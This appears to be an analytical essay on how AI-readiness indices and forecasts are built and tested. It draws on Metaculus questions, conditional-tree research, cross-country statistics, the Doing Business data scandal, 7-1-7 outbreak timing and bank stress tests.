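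Few people make these forecasts. By June 2026, Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier* had 51 forecasters. *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (2025), by the user sandman, had 63, and the question about sharing benefits had 33. By comparison, about 1,900 people had forecast the date of AGI.

The forecast about alignment experts' views has moved the most. The median answer to Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025) was 29.8% in March 2025, rose to 40.6% by September, and then halved by the following June.

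The first two questions in the table depend on the least cooperative company. If one frontier lab works alone, the answer to the first is No, and if one lab releases a single unevaluated model, the answer to the second is Yes. Suppose there are six labs, each with an independent 80% chance of having all its models evaluated. The chance that at least one lab skips an evaluation is about 74% (1 − 0.8⁶), and with ten labs it would be about 89%. The index could therefore fall because more companies reached the frontier, even if none became less careful. That may be the right result if one dangerous model is enough to cause a disaster, but it makes the index a poor measure of how the typical lab behaves.

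### From probabilities to a score

Hickman describes the index as the weighted average of its questions. A question's weight reflects how informative it is compared with the others, and whether a Yes should raise or lower the index. The announcement gives no fuller formula, but the simplest one that fits the scale is

index = 100 × Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ(2*p*ᵢ − 1) / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of a Yes to question *i* and *w*ᵢ is the question's weight. The sign *s*ᵢ is +1 if a Yes would be good news and −1 if it would be bad news, as with the question about unevaluated models. 2*p* − 1 converts a probability of 0% to −1, 50% to 0 and 100% to +1.

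Suppose an index has two questions on which a Yes would be good news. The first has a probability of 70% and a weight of 3, and the second has a probability of 20% and a weight of 1. They count as 0.4 and −0.6, so the index is

100 × (3 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.6)) / 4 = +15

Once the questions resolve, each probability becomes 0 or 1, and the final index can only be +100, +50, −50 or −100. If the two events are independent, the chances of these results are 14%, 56%, 6% and 24%, and the average result, weighted by these chances, is +15. Hickman explains that, in this sense, the index is a forecast of its own final value. The most likely final value, however, is +50.

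The average also doesn't show how likely it is that everything goes wrong at once. Suppose two questions have equal weights and probabilities of 50%. The chance that both turn out badly is 25% if the events are independent and 50% if they always turn out the same way, but the index is 0 in both cases. Real failures may well be linked. For example, a government that opposes regulation might block both an auditing law and a public list of incidents.

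With equal weights on the four questions in the table, the formula gives about −56 for autumn 2025 and −72 for June 2026, assuming the forecast for sharing benefits stayed at 0.5%. The alignment question lowers the score by about ten points and the evaluation question by about eight, while the collaboration question raises it slightly. This only illustrates where a fall could come from, because the real index has other questions and different weights. The calculation also treats 19.8% of experts as a 19.8% chance, which is an arbitrary choice because the announcement discusses only yes-or-no questions.

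The index's level depends heavily on which questions are chosen, as the question about sharing benefits shows. At 0.5% it counts as −99, so with an eighth of the total weight it would pull the index about 12 points lower than a question at 50% would. If the workshop had chosen an easier goal, the index would be higher, but the world would be no readier. A change in the index is therefore more informative than its level, provided the questions and weights stay the same. Forecasters are also 99.5% sure of the answer to this question, so by the logic of the oracle it is nearly wasted.

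### What the index does not forecast

Metaculus created its indexes for important questions that are hard to define precisely, such as whether the world will be ready for AGI. The people who write a readiness index choose events that seem to point towards readiness, and forecasters estimate how likely those events are. They don't have to specify what a good outcome would be, and nobody forecasts whether the events would make the arrival of AGI go better. A public list of incidents, for instance, would reduce harm only if developers or regulators used it to prevent later ones.

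Some of the questions come closer than national indices usually do to measuring whether a capacity is used. An index based on documents could record that a country has an institute for evaluating AI models, while the Metaculus question is about whether companies will release models without an evaluation.

Workshop participants also assumed that AGI would arrive in 2030, but the forecasting questions in the table are not conditional on that. Suppose forecasters see a 25% chance that AGI arrives that year. They put the chance of an auditing law at 60% if it does, because alarming progress would push legislators to act, and at 20% if it doesn't. Their overall forecast is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%, or 30%. The index would use 30%, although the forecast that matches the workshop's assumption is 60%. The overall forecast could instead be too high if a race to build AGI made companies and governments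 less cautious.

AGI's arrival date is very uncertain. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was February 2033. A few months later, it was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. If AGI arrived in 2028, a law passed at the end of 2029 would raise the index but come too late.

### Choosing questions by what their answers would change

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, developed a stricter way to choose questions. It begins with a precisely defined outcome and looks for earlier events that would change people's forecasts of it. The institute calls the resulting diagrams conditional trees, because each branch shows the forecast that would follow if an event did or didn't happen. Hickman, who helped write the institute's report, says it helped inspire the Metaculus indexes. The indexes were meant to be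 quicker to make and don't require an exact final question.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used human extinction from AI as its outcome, defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records). Each person estimated the probability of the outcome, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that estimate. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions.

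Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or did not happen. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate each question's *value of information*, which depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their mind.

A simple measure with the same logic is the average size of the change:

expected change = *q* × |*a* − *u*| + (1 − *q*) × |*b* − *u*|

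Here *u* is the present forecast of the outcome, *q* is the chance of a Yes, and *a* and *b* are the forecasts after a Yes and after a No. In this invented example, a forecaster sees a 5% chance of catastrophe:

| Question | Chance of Yes | Forecast after Yes | Forecast after No | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 13% | 3% | 3.2 points |
| B | 1% | 40% | 4.65% | 0.7 points |
| C | 50% | 5% | 5% | 0 |

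Asking question A is worth more than asking question B because a Yes to B, though far more alarming than a Yes to A, is very unlikely. The answer to question C has no bearing on the catastrophe, however interesting it may be. The forecasts after Yes and No, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average 5%, or the forecaster is inconsistent.

The answer to the most valuable possible question would show for certain whether the catastrophe was coming. It would have a 5% chance of raising the forecast by 95 points and a 95% chance of lowering it by five, for an expected change of 9.5 points. The expected change from Question A is about a third of that. McCaslin and colleagues also report scores as a percentage of the maximum, though their real questions scored much lower.

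They compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. These are some of the highest scorers from each set:

| Question | Origin | Average score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
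| AI systems take away the assets or freedoms of part of a population | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| "Superalignment" succeeds | Platforms | 0.28% |
| An AI passes a Turing test that settles a well-known bet | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Restrictions on computing power | Platforms | 0.13% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). For questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was 11, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

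The comparison is a fairly weak test, since people usually write platform questions because the events themselves matter, not to shed light on extinction. The eight superforecasters also had to judge small probabilities and distant dates very quickly. Still, gaps this large suggest that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how informative it is.

The two highest-scoring questions concern harm that has already begun, while a question about restrictions on computing power, a possible safeguard, scored only 0.13%. A score weighted by value of information might therefore be more a warning system than a measure of readiness. A government could use it to see that danger was growing, but not necessarily to decide what to build. Forecasting a different outcome, such as economic losses in the first year after AGI, might give safeguards more weight.

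The weights would also depend on whose beliefs the analysts used. The experts, who were very worried about AI, put the probability of extinction at 17% on average and tended to value questions about alignment and advanced capabilities. The superforecasters were relatively sceptical and tended to prefer questions about concrete harm. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the groups' preferences differed because of their views on risk or because of their skills and training.

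### Why a conditional forecast does not show cause

The forecast of a catastrophe "if a treaty is signed" may differ from the forecast "if no treaty is signed" even if the treaty has no effect. It can even make a useful treaty look harmful. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an alarming AI incident, which would make both a treaty and a catastrophe more likely. In either case, a treaty halves the risk:

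| | Incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a treaty | 60% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a treaty | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a treaty | 10% | 1% |

A treaty follows an incident in 12% of all cases and comes without one in 8%. The risk given a treaty is therefore (0.12 × 10% + 0.08 × 1%) / 0.20, or 6.4%. The same calculation gives 3.8% without a treaty. News of a treaty should raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk, because it suggests that an incident has happened, but signing one is still the right decision. An index that took its plus and minus signs from these forecasts would count the treaty against the world's readiness.

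The incident is a confounder, as income was in the pandemic studies. Forecasters could separate its effect by giving one pair of forecasts for a world with an incident and another for a world without one, but they would have to think of every important confounder.

A real pair of forecasts has the same ambiguity. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement committing* (2023) concerned a promise to constrain AI capabilities before 2026. A Metaculus conditional pair with 15 forecasters gave an AGI date of May 2030 if the labs made the promise and April 2028 if they didn't. The forecasters may have thought the promise would delay AGI by about two years, or that the labs would make it only if progress was already slow.

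The first of these forecasts applied only if the labs made the promise. They didn't, so Metaculus annulled it, and its accuracy will never be known. Only one forecast in a conditional pair can ever be scored, so the supposed effect, which is the difference between the two, can't be checked. Forecasters also had little reason to think hard about the annulled forecast, since the chance of the promise had fallen to 0.5% in November 2025.

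Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs the institute's extinction question with four of its most informative indicators. Those forecasts run until 2100, and if the answer is Yes, few people will be alive to score them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether forecasters change their minds as much as they expected to, which could begin when the first indicators resolve in 2030. This would test how well forecasters predict their own changes of mind, but not whether the indicators are connected to extinction.

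### How far to trust the forecasts and the weights

Forecasts of the individual questions are much easier to check. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a Yes counts as 1 and a No as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports an average of 0.127 for the Metaculus community across all questions, which is clearly better than guessing.

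That average may not hold for AI, where a few years of progress can overturn the assumptions behind a forecast. One related question has already resolved in part. In September 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 64% chance that a leading AI lab would have no internal safety team in 2026, and the answer was Yes. The Brier score for that forecast is (1 − 0.64)², or 0.13, which is close to the site's average, but one result is very little evidence of accuracy. The forecasts of when AGI will arrive are less reassuring. Their median moved by more than two years within a few months, so it must have been well off either before or after the change.

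Even so, the Metaculus index is easier to correct than the national indices. Its questions have dates, and their answers are public once they resolve, so anyone can see which forecasts were wrong. The index can also change within days of a new law or a shift in a lab's policy, while the AIPI still described 2023 almost three years later.

The weights have no such check. Hickman hopes that readers will disagree with them, and concedes that an index's weights may be completely "vibes-based". Metaculus could instead base the weights on the value of information, but that takes far more work, as McCaslin and colleagues found after more than 20 interviews and 75 questions. Metaculus would also have to decide what the index is supposed to predict.

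In January 2030, Metaculus could find that its forecasters had judged all eight questions well. That would be an achievement in forecasting, but it would not show how much weight each question should have. The forecasts would be just as accurate if the incident list had a weight of ten and the auditing law a weight of one, or the reverse.

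## Why it is hard to test a score against advanced AI

Researchers could find out how much weight each part of a readiness score deserves by comparing scores with how countries fare once advanced AI arrives. They would first have to decide what it means to fare well, and there is no obvious way to measure that for AI. By contrast, most researchers who studied COVID-19 agreed that deaths were the main thing to count, though they argued about how to count them.

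### Choosing an outcome

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which systems exist and who has them. It distinguishes three ways to adapt. Avoidance makes harmful uses of AI more difficult or costly, defence stops a harmful use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage once it has succeeded. If criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving them access, the company can hide its staff's contact details (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence) and plant false documents on its servers to mislead the criminals (remedy).

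Bernardi and colleagues apply this to three risks:

| Risk | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Criminalise interference, check that accounts belong to people | Public awareness campaigns, tools that detect AI content | Investigate openly, rerun the election in extreme cases |
| Attacks on power, water or hospitals | International agreements, detection of intruders | Use AI to find and repair software flaws | Backup power, compensation, repair drills |
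| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Restrict automation of high-stakes decisions | Human approval, audits, protection for whistleblowers | Remove harmful systems, share reports of incidents |

Little in the table would help someone who loses their job, and generous unemployment pay would not restart a power station. In a hypothetical example, workers who lose their jobs to AI in country A keep 90% of their income, but a cyberattack closes the country's hospitals for 20 days. In country B, such workers keep 60%, but a cyberattack closes hospitals for only two days. A score that ranks A above B would correctly rank how well the countries handle job losses, but not how well they handle cyberattacks.

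The result can also depend on how researchers measure a single kind of harm. Bernardi and colleagues point out that people who lose their jobs could receive more in compensation than they used to earn. A country where this happened would do badly if researchers counted lost jobs and well if they counted lost income.

Researchers would also have to establish that AI caused the harm. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI's role in harm is often much more indirect than tobacco's role in disease. If unemployment rises, for example, the cause may be AI, a recession or both. A country that keeps better records of AI incidents will also appear to have more of them, as happened with COVID-19 deaths.

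Researchers can still test a score against several outcomes separately, without agreeing on one. Frankel and Saravelos tested their financial indicators this way against currencies, stock markets and output, and researchers could do the same with jobs, fraud and hospital closures. The lack of an agreed outcome limits only what any one test can show. The exception is a loss of control that amounts to an existential catastrophe, which may be impossible to test against because there might be nobody left to make the comparison.

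### How many countries a test needs

Once they have an outcome, researchers need enough countries to tell a real relation from a coincidence. A common standard is 80% power, meaning that a study would detect a real correlation of a given size four times out of five. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of countries needed is roughly

n = (2.80 / atanh *r*)² + 3

Here *r* is the true correlation, and atanh *r* equals ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)). After this conversion, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever its size. An estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to reach that threshold, the true value must lie another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 standard errors from zero.

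| True correlation | Countries needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 47 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.1 | About 780 |

StatsDirect's *Sample Size for Pearson's Correlation* also gives 47 as the sample size needed to detect a correlation of 0.4. The world has about 195 countries, so even data on all of them would be barely enough to detect a correlation of 0.2. Stanford's AI index covers 36 countries, enough to detect correlations of about 0.45 or more.

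Testing whether a score predicts anything beyond what income predicts is much harder. In Fan and Nguyen's sample, the AIPI correlates at 0.90 with income, so only 19% of its variation is independent of income. Suppose income alone accounted for 30% of the variation in some harm and, among countries with equal incomes, a one-standard-deviation rise in the AIPI reduced that harm by 0.3 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 320 countries to detect the AIPI's contribution with 80% power.

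The formula also assumes that every country is an independent case, but neighbouring countries tend to have similar histories, climates and institutions. *Neighbours and relatives* gives the example of Nobel prizes and IKEA stores, which correlate across countries because both are concentrated in northern Europe. Each additional Scandinavian country makes the coincidence look more convincing.

Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give an approximate formula for how much such clustering inflates the variance of an estimate:

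inflation = 1 + *ρ*ₓ × *ρ*ᵤ × (*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the average number of countries in a region, *ρ*ₓ measures how similar the scores within a region are, and *ρ*ᵤ measures the same for the part of the outcome that the score doesn't explain. If regions have ten countries on average and both similarities are 0.6, the inflation is 1 + 0.36 × 9, or 4.24. The 194 countries then provide about as much information as 46 independent ones, which is not quite enough to detect a correlation of 0.4.

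Treating countries as independent data points can produce false discoveries. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables clustered strongly by location but had no effect on each other. An ordinary regression found a significant relation in up to 77% of the simulations, when it should have done so in 5%. They also reanalysed 12 published correlations between countries. After they controlled for geographical closeness and related languages, six were compatible with no relation.

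Better statistical models can help. When Claessens and colleagues included the distances between nations in their model, false discoveries under strong clustering fell to 23%. That is still too many, but the model retained at least 80% power to detect a true correlation of 0.3. Researchers could therefore test whether a score is fairly strongly related to an outcome. But they have almost no chance of showing that a score like the AIPI predicts an outcome modestly better than income does if countries are their only cases.

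### Harms that begin abroad

National scores may also describe the wrong actors, because whether a dangerous AI system exists and who can get hold of it may depend on a few companies. Most countries have no such company to regulate.

A country's own rules can't remove this danger. Bernardi and colleagues expect that some countries will remain permissive even if others require safeguards, and that some developers will release models without them. The French company Mistral released some of its models without safeguards so that users could test their own moderation. A careful developer's model can also be stolen or leaked. In 2023, Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

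A government can set up a capable institution and still depend on decisions it doesn't control. Britain created an AI Safety Institute to evaluate the most advanced models. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 news report that the institute had not received access to these models before their release, partly because companies found it hard to deal with institutes in several countries.

If a harm affects every country equally, no national score can correlate with it because there are no differences to explain. Scores for the countries where the leading developers are based might still matter, but there are too few of those countries for a statistical test. Scores for the developers themselves would be more relevant, but there are few of them too.

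The case for national scores is that the same hazard can do very different amounts of damage in different places. For example, two countries might face attacks from the same AI system when only one has hospitals with backup power and staff who have practised working without computers. National scores can be tested against such differences in damage, but not against the chance that a company somewhere releases a dangerous system, or against a disaster that no national defence protects against.

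### A hazard that keeps changing

Even a successful test might soon be out of date, because AI capabilities can quickly become cheaper and more widespread. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, the computing alone cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, according to Bernardi and colleagues, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had used.

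In 2020, a sensible indicator might have been whether a government supervised the few companies that could afford to train an advanced model. Four years later, a government could still have received a full score for supervising those companies, even though many others had the same capability. The indicator would have been accurate but would have covered a much smaller share of the risk.

The AIPI, which uses data from 2023, may have similar gaps. Levy Yeyati notes that one ranking may use data from 2022 and another data from 2023, so a difference between them may reflect a change in AI or in the country rather than a disagreement.

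Waiting for results makes the problem worse. If researchers fix a score in 2027 and measure outcomes until 2030, they will learn whether it predicted harm from the AI systems of those years, but capabilities may have changed again by the time they publish. In the financial crisis of 2008–09, fast growth went from a sign of safety to a sign of danger, and a readiness indicator could reverse in the same way.

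One answer is to measure a country's general ability to adapt instead of its defences against particular systems. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. They use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep doing this. A society that can complete the cycle quickly should be better able to deal with systems nobody has yet imagined.

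This is plausible, and the pandemic provides some support, since deaths were more closely related to general government effectiveness than to laboratories. But a measure of general competence may be hard to distinguish from existing measures of good government, or from income. It also doesn't measure how quickly a society adapts. British society adapted to the dangers of smoking over decades, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them. Researchers can still test a measure while the hazard is changing, but each result applies to a particular period, so they have to keep repeating the test.

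### Harm that preparation prevents

It can also be hard to tell whether preparation worked. If a government repairs the software in its power stations and no blackout follows, the repairs may have prevented one, or nobody may have attacked. An index that had predicted blackouts might look wrong because the government acted on the prediction.

Comparing countries solves part of the problem. If preparation works, prepared countries should have less harm than unprepared countries that face the same danger. However, governments may prepare most where the danger is greatest. In this invented example, preparation cuts the share of attacks that succeed from 50% to 20%:

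| | Attempted attacks | Share that succeed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared country with many enemies | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Unprepared country with few enemies | 10 | 50% | 5 |

The prepared country has four times as many successful attacks, so a simple comparison would make preparation look harmful. Comparing the share of attacks that succeed gives the right answer, but researchers can calculate that share only if they know about the attacks that failed. Companies and governments may not notice those attacks or may prefer to keep them secret.

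Comparisons between countries also fail when one country's preparation protects the others. If an American laboratory finds a flaw in widely used software and the manufacturer repairs it everywhere, countries that did nothing are as safe from that flaw as the United States, which paid for the work. That work may have been very valuable, but it would not produce a difference between countries.

Researchers can sometimes evaluate prevention. Bernardi and colleagues note that British pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. Such deaths had been common for years, so researchers could compare the numbers before and after these measures. They can do the same with AI-assisted fraud, which may fall after a bank introduces a new check but probably won't disappear.

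A catastrophe that has never happened has no earlier rate to compare with. Suppose a country has a 2% chance per year of a disastrous AI failure, and preparation halves it. Over ten years, the chance of no disaster is about 82% without preparation and 90% with it, so ten years without a disaster would be very weak evidence for either case. Successful prevention therefore makes a score harder to test against frequent harms and nearly impossible to test against a single unprecedented catastrophe.

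### When governments aim for the score

Publishing a score can change what it measures. Under Goodhart's law, a statistic tends to become a worse guide to reality once people have a reason to raise it. A government that wants a better AI ranking can publish a strategy more quickly and cheaply than it can train thousands of officials. If the index gives similar credit for both, many governments will choose the strategy.

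Levy Yeyati calls this investing "for the index". He reports that several Latin American countries published AI strategies, often in English, to become more visible in rankings such as Oxford Insights', even when they had almost no budget to carry them out. He describes this evidence as anecdotal. His other examples, such as the United Arab Emirates' recruitment of foreign experts, are also hard to interpret, because a government might want experts even if hiring them did not improve the country's ranking.

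There is much more evidence about Doing Business, the World Bank's former ranking of how easy governments made it to start and run a company. In a 2005 paper, Bank staff defended using a single rank on the grounds that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, conclude that countries responded to the ranking and chose reforms strategically to improve their positions.

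Some governments made their Doing Business rank an official goal. According to World Bank IEG's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, a review by the Bank's own evaluators, Russia's president decreed in 2012 that the country should rise from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. India and Morocco aimed for the top 50. The review also describes a country that greatly simplified its procedure for construction permits, which the ranking rewarded, but businesses still had to meet an official at the end who expected a bribe.

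The ranking also exposed the people who compiled it to pressure. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers hired by the Bank, report that the final draft in October 2017 put China 85th, down from 78th. The Bank was then asking its member countries, including China, for more capital.

Under pressure from senior management, staff looked for ways to improve China's result. Adding Hong Kong's data would have lifted China to 70th, but management rejected this for political reasons. Staff instead changed three data points, including one for a law whose effects experts disagreed about. These changes raised China's score by less than one point, enough to move it back up seven places to 78th.

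Machen and colleagues found that staff had also altered data for the 2020 edition. Staff raised Saudi Arabia's score to move it past Jordan on a list of the most improved countries, and withheld credit for some of Azerbaijan's reforms. The Bank sold advice to governments, sometimes on the subjects it scored, and Saudi Arabia was an important client. Most of the employees the lawyers interviewed brought up this conflict of interest.

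Staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, and the Bank paused the next edition. BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reported that the Bank later published corrected results that put China 85th. The World Bank (2021) closed Doing Business in September 2021.

Staff altered the data of only four economies, which by itself would hardly have changed a correlation across all the ranked countries. But a senior manager also brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score, and the change lowered many other countries' scores too. The affair also gives reason for caution about individual ranks and about publishers that advise the governments they score.

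An AI index now has some of the same features. According to UzDaily, a key objective of Uzbekistan's AI strategy, approved in October 2024, is to reach the top 50 of Oxford Insights' index. The President of Uzbekistan's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026) reports that the country has risen 25 places to 62nd. The Government of Uzbekistan's *Uzbekistan Advances 25 Positions in Global AI Readiness Ranking* links the rise to cooperation with Oxford Insights that began in 2024, and mentions talks about a local office for the consultancy.

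*Uzbekistan improves position in Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (Ismailov, 2026) reports uneven scores for the country, with 88.50 for policy capacity but only 45.87 for AI infrastructure and 39.61 for resilience. A government chasing a rank could produce this pattern, but so could one that sensibly began by writing a plan. Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone altered Uzbekistan's scores. Still, a consultancy that helps a government improve and then scores it has a conflict of interest similar to the World Bank's.

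Cosmetic improvements would make any later test less sensitive. Suppose a score correlates at 0.40 with an outcome before governments start trying to raise their scores. If cosmetic changes unrelated to real capacity then account for half the variation in scores, the correlation falls to about 0.28. Researchers would need 96 countries instead of 47 to detect it.

However, governments often raise their rank by making real improvements. The World Bank's evaluators counted 2,960 reforms between 2010 and 2020, and found that agencies set up to raise a country's rank often went on to make reforms that the ranking didn't reward. Morocco's committee, for example, later extended its work to regions the ranking didn't cover. If AI rankings have similar effects, part of the rise in scores will reflect greater capacity. Researchers can therefore still test a score despite Goodhart's law, but if a score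 passes a test before governments start trying to raise it, that result may no longer hold afterwards.

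## What a testable measure of AI readiness would contain

A measure of AI readiness is testable if a later result could show it was wrong. People who build indices from laws, strategies and agencies rarely name such a result. An index of how quickly countries deal with real problems is easier to test, because researchers can also time the responses to new problems as they arise. Stoto and colleagues recount that after COVID-19, an independent panel called for preparedness measures that reflect how systems work under real stress. Some health ministries now measure how long their work on outbreaks takes.

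### Timing the response to outbreaks

Under the 7-1-7 target, a country has seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the responsible health authority, and seven more days to complete its early response. If a disease isn't normally present, the outbreak is counted as emerging on the day its first known patient develops symptoms. The detection date is the day anyone first records the outbreak. The early response consists of seven actions, including starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory, arranging treatment and infection control, and informing the affected communities.

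*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events between 2018 and 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The table shows how many events met each part of the target.

| Kind of event | Events | Detected in 7 days | Notified in 1 day | Response complete in 7 days | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
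| Viral haemorrhagic fevers | 11 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vaccine-preventable diseases | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Respiratory diseases | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Diseases from food or water | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Diseases spread by insects and ticks | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Animal diseases and poisonings | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **All** | **41** | **22 (54%)** | **29 (71%)** | **20 (49%)** | **11 (27%)** |

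The measured response time depends on which action is used as the endpoint. Officials began at least one of the seven actions within a day of notification in 80% of events, but they finished all seven within a week in only 49%. A country that counted only the first action could therefore truthfully report a fast response even if it took much longer to finish the rest.

Timing real events also reveals problems that a list of capacities misses. Officials in the five countries named 291 factors that had delayed or sped up their work, and Bochner and colleagues tried to match each one to an indicator in the Joint External Evaluation. Forty had no matching indicator, including poor mobile phone coverage and a lack of public trust. Another 40 fell under an indicator whose scoring rules didn't cover the relevant ability. More than a quarter of the factors would therefore not have affected the countries'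 scores. Timing can also show whether a change worked. After Nigeria set up a fund for investigating outbreaks early, the median time to respond fell from six days to two.

The countries chose the events behind the 27% themselves, and the officials who had handled those events supplied the dates, so the figure doesn't estimate how often countries meet the target. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* avoids the selection problem by covering all 1,435 events that met Thailand's criteria for a national health threat between January 2024 and June 2025. Half of them met the full target. This doesn't show that Thailand is twice as good as the other five countries, because their events were hand-picked. Both studies also leave out outbreaks that nobody detected. A country with very poor surveillance may therefore have few slow detections on record,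 much as countries with poor death records reported few COVID-19 deaths.

Meeting the target has also not been proven to save lives. Bochner and colleagues leave the link with illness and deaths to later research. *Estimating the impact of decreasing vaccination response times for outbreaks* simulated outbreaks in low- and middle-income countries and found that starting vaccination within 15 days cut the expected burden by about 80% for cholera and 35% for meningococcal meningitis. But earlier vaccination will nearly always reduce the burden in an epidemic model where vaccines protect people, so the simulation shows how large the benefit might be, not that faster countries have had fewer deaths. Even so, 7-1-7 is a fairer test of outbreak capacity scores than total deaths.

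### Exercises and bank stress tests

Some kinds of AI harm happen too rarely for anyone to time the response to real cases, so an exercise is the obvious substitute. A hospital could switch off its computers without warning for eight hours and count how many operations it had to cancel. The result would mean little unless hospitals that do well in exercises also do well in real failures, and hardly anyone has checked whether they do.

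Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014), in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, found little research on how exercise data support conclusions about a real response. A later review by Skryabina and colleagues, summarised by the American government's health emergency library ASPR TRACIE, found that exercises improved people's knowledge and confidence but that their effect on actual emergencies was unclear. Medical responders to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing who had taken part in earlier exercises told interviewers that the practice had helped them, according to *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*. They may well be right, but an exercise can help everyone who takes part without revealing who will perform best. To test whether exercise results predict performance, researchers would have to compare each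 hospital's result in an exercise with its result in a later emergency.

Banking has better evidence. In a stress test, supervisors describe a recession and each bank estimates how much it would lose. The recession in the scenario almost never happens, which seems to make the estimates impossible to check. Camara, Pessarossi and Philippon (2017), in *Back-testing European stress tests*, found a way round this for the European Union's 2014 test. They used the banks' answers to estimate how sensitive each bank was to the economy, with a model that in simplified form is

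log(*l* / (1 − *l*)) = *α* + *β* × *θ* × *y*

Here *l* is the share of a bank's loans that it loses, and *y* combines growth, inflation and unemployment in the country where the bank lends. *θ* is how strongly loans in that country react to the economy, *β* is how strongly this bank's loans react, and *α* reflects the bank's usual losses. Camara and colleagues estimated *α*, *β* and *θ* from the scenarios. They then used the real economic figures for 2014 and 2015 to predict losses, and compared the predictions with the actual losses.

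The banks' projections for a normal economy accounted for 29% of the variation in actual losses. The model then explained 43% of the remaining deviations in 2014 and 21% in 2015. The stress test therefore had incremental validity, which none of the AI or pandemic indices has reliably shown.

The same method could work for AI because it doesn't require anyone to forecast the hazard. Organisers could run exercises with 10, 100 and 1,000 serious software flaws in a week and record how the delay in fixing them grows. When a different number of flaws appears in a real week, they could use the exercise results to predict the delay and compare it with the actual one.

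But the 2014 result has limits that would apply to AI too. Growth in those two years was slightly better than in the normal scenario, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the test would perform in a deep recession. Camara and colleagues had to leave out 32 banks that governments had supported after the 2008 crisis. Banks in countries with fragile banking systems tended to lose more than the model predicted, so the test was too lenient where a warning mattered most. Camara and colleagues also applied their method to the 2011 test, which had weaker central quality control, and found that its results were much less predictive.

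A stress test can also fail completely. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American companies that held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages, had to pass one from 2002. According to Frame, Gerardi and Willen's *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), in 24 consecutive quarters, up to June 2008, both reported far more capital than the test required. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury. Mortgage defaults during the crisis were four to five times what the regulator's model predicted.

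The regulator had fitted the model to mortgages from 1979 to 1997 and never updated it, although lenders had since changed whom they lent to. Its scenario was also too mild. House prices in the scenario rose for the first ten quarters and then fell by 11%, while actual prices fell by 18%. Frame and colleagues calculate that an updated model that included information such as borrowers' credit scores would have revealed a shortage of capital a year earlier.

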